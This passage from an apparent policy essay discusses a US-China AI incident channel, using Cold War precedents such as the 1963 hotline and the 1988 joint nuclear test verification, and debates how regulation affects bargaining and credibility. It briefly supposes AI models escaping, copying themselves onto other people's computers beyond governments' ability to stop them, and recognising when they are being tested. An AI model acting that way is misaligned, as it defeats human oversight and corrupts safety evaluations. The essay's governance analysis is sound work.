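Reporting delays could also be a problem. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a covered incident. If the developer used all of that time and officials took another day to approve a message to China, Beijing would receive it four days later. China's own cybersecurity rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour, so Beijing could spend almost four days planning a response to an attack that nobody had ordered.

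The lab may not even be the first to know, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The channel should therefore also let the victim's government ask whether an attack is the other country's accident. (Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team had used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence, because the safeguards on American models had blocked the work.)

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only that the two countries accept that both are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. He recommends named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, doubts that officials would use the channel effectively. Harjani, Lim and Kok also note that companies have no part in it so far, which is a serious gap because companies run the models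 and would usually have the facts about an incident.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes regular meetings modelled on the two countries' talks about military accidents at sea. It argues that such talks can last if the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, since China cancelled a round in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

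### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. It used teleprinters, and the written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

The best-known early use of the hotline came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, the United States launched aircraft from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. His message was a good incident notice because it was quick and specific, and it explained an action that Soviet commanders could have mistaken for the United States joining the war.

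A hotline doesn't ensure that governments will use it or be honest when they do. When President Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, he received an explanation he considered false. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government didn't warn other countries, which learned of the accident two days later because a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to notify each other of such accidents.

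The United States and China have had trouble even making contact. According to Lim and Kok, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

When Johnson used the hotline, he knew where his planes were going because he commanded the military that sent them, but a president using an AI channel would know about an escaped model only if a company had told the government. Both leaders on the hotline could also order their forces to stop, whereas both governments might be unable to stop AI agents that have copied themselves to other people's computers.

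### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment dealt with a disagreement about measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, or 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty didn't take effect until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions well enough to catch a violation.

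The Soviet side wanted to rely on seismic waves, which distant instruments can record. But the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger to those instruments than an American one of the same size. This difference may explain some apparent violations. The Americans preferred to put a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and technicians calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the crushing spreads. This method requires foreign technicians to work close to a nuclear weapon.

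In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The teams could compare methods on explosions that both had observed at close range, without waiting for the political argument to be settled. The two countries signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

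The experiment gave each side evidence it couldn't have produced alone, and showed that foreigners could take a useful measurement without learning how the bomb worked. The United States and China could try something similar with computing. Each could run a training job of known size on older chips and let the other estimate its size from power use and from signals the chips give off. If the estimates were usually wrong by a factor of ten, both governments would know that a limit on training runs wasn't yet enforceable. They would have learned this without putting a valuable model at risk.

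The comparison with nuclear testing fails for a model's abilities. An explosion releases a certain amount of energy, and two honest teams measuring it should get about the same answer. A model's measured hacking ability depends on the tools it has, how hard the testers try and whether it recognises the test. The governments also owned the bombs and the test sites, while private companies own most frontier models and would have to agree to take part or be legally ordered to.

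### Does regulation weaken a country's hand?

Critics of American regulation argue that the government shouldn't slow American labs when it could offer to do so in exchange for concessions from China. If Congress slows the labs without a deal, they say, China benefits and has no reason to offer anything in return.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-year limit on training would harm the country adopting it by 2 units and benefit the other by 3. If both countries adopt the limit, each gains 1. If the United States adopts it unconditionally, China gains 3 by doing nothing and only 1 by adopting the limit too. But if American law ends the limit almost immediately unless China adopts the same one, China must choose between gaining 1 and gaining roughly nothing, so it has a reason to agree. The critics' objection applies to unconditional limits, but a legislature can make the limit conditional.

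A conditional limit works only if the threat to drop it is believable. Suppose the limit also gives the United States a safety benefit of 4 at home. The United States then has a net gain of 2 from keeping the limit whatever China does, so China can ignore the threat. But the United States has little reason to regret a limit that makes it better off even if China does not reciprocate.

Most existing rules would be poor bargaining chips. Requiring American labs to publish safety frameworks or report incidents doesn't give China much, so the United States loses little leverage by doing it first. China's controls on chatbots don't seem to have hurt its position in these talks either.

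American bargaining power comes mostly from chips, which China wants and has trouble making. American regulators had similar power over Japanese banks in the 1980s, and they kept it even though the United States had already regulated its own banks. But trading chips for a promise on safety would help Chinese labs go faster. The trade makes sense only if the promise is worth more than the computing power, and that depends heavily on whether compliance can be verified.

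### Does regulation make promises believable?

Supporters of regulation answer that a government can't credibly promise restraint by companies it doesn't control. Suppose Trump told Xi that no American lab would train a model above a certain size. The White House Accord contains no such limit and no penalty, so a lab that disagreed could train one anyway. Xi would have to trust six chief executives as well as the president. A law with inspectors and serious fines would solve much of that problem.

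Governments also need people who can carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the two leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". For example, Washington can't promise to use the incident channel to tell Beijing about an escaped model if American labs have no clear duty to report it to Washington.

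One good objection is that a government can repeal its own rules. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to undo, since Congress would have to vote to repeal it. Another good objection is that outsiders have less reason to rely on China's rules, even though they are more stable, because Chinese courts and newspapers can't hold the Communist Party to its own law.

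The other objection is that domestic law may not cover the projects a rival fears most. China's chatbot measures exempt AI that isn't offered to the public, and a US law on commercial developers might not apply to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme under civilian cover after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Even if Xi had good reason to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic were obeying an American limit, he might still worry about a secret government model, which only some form of verification could rule out.
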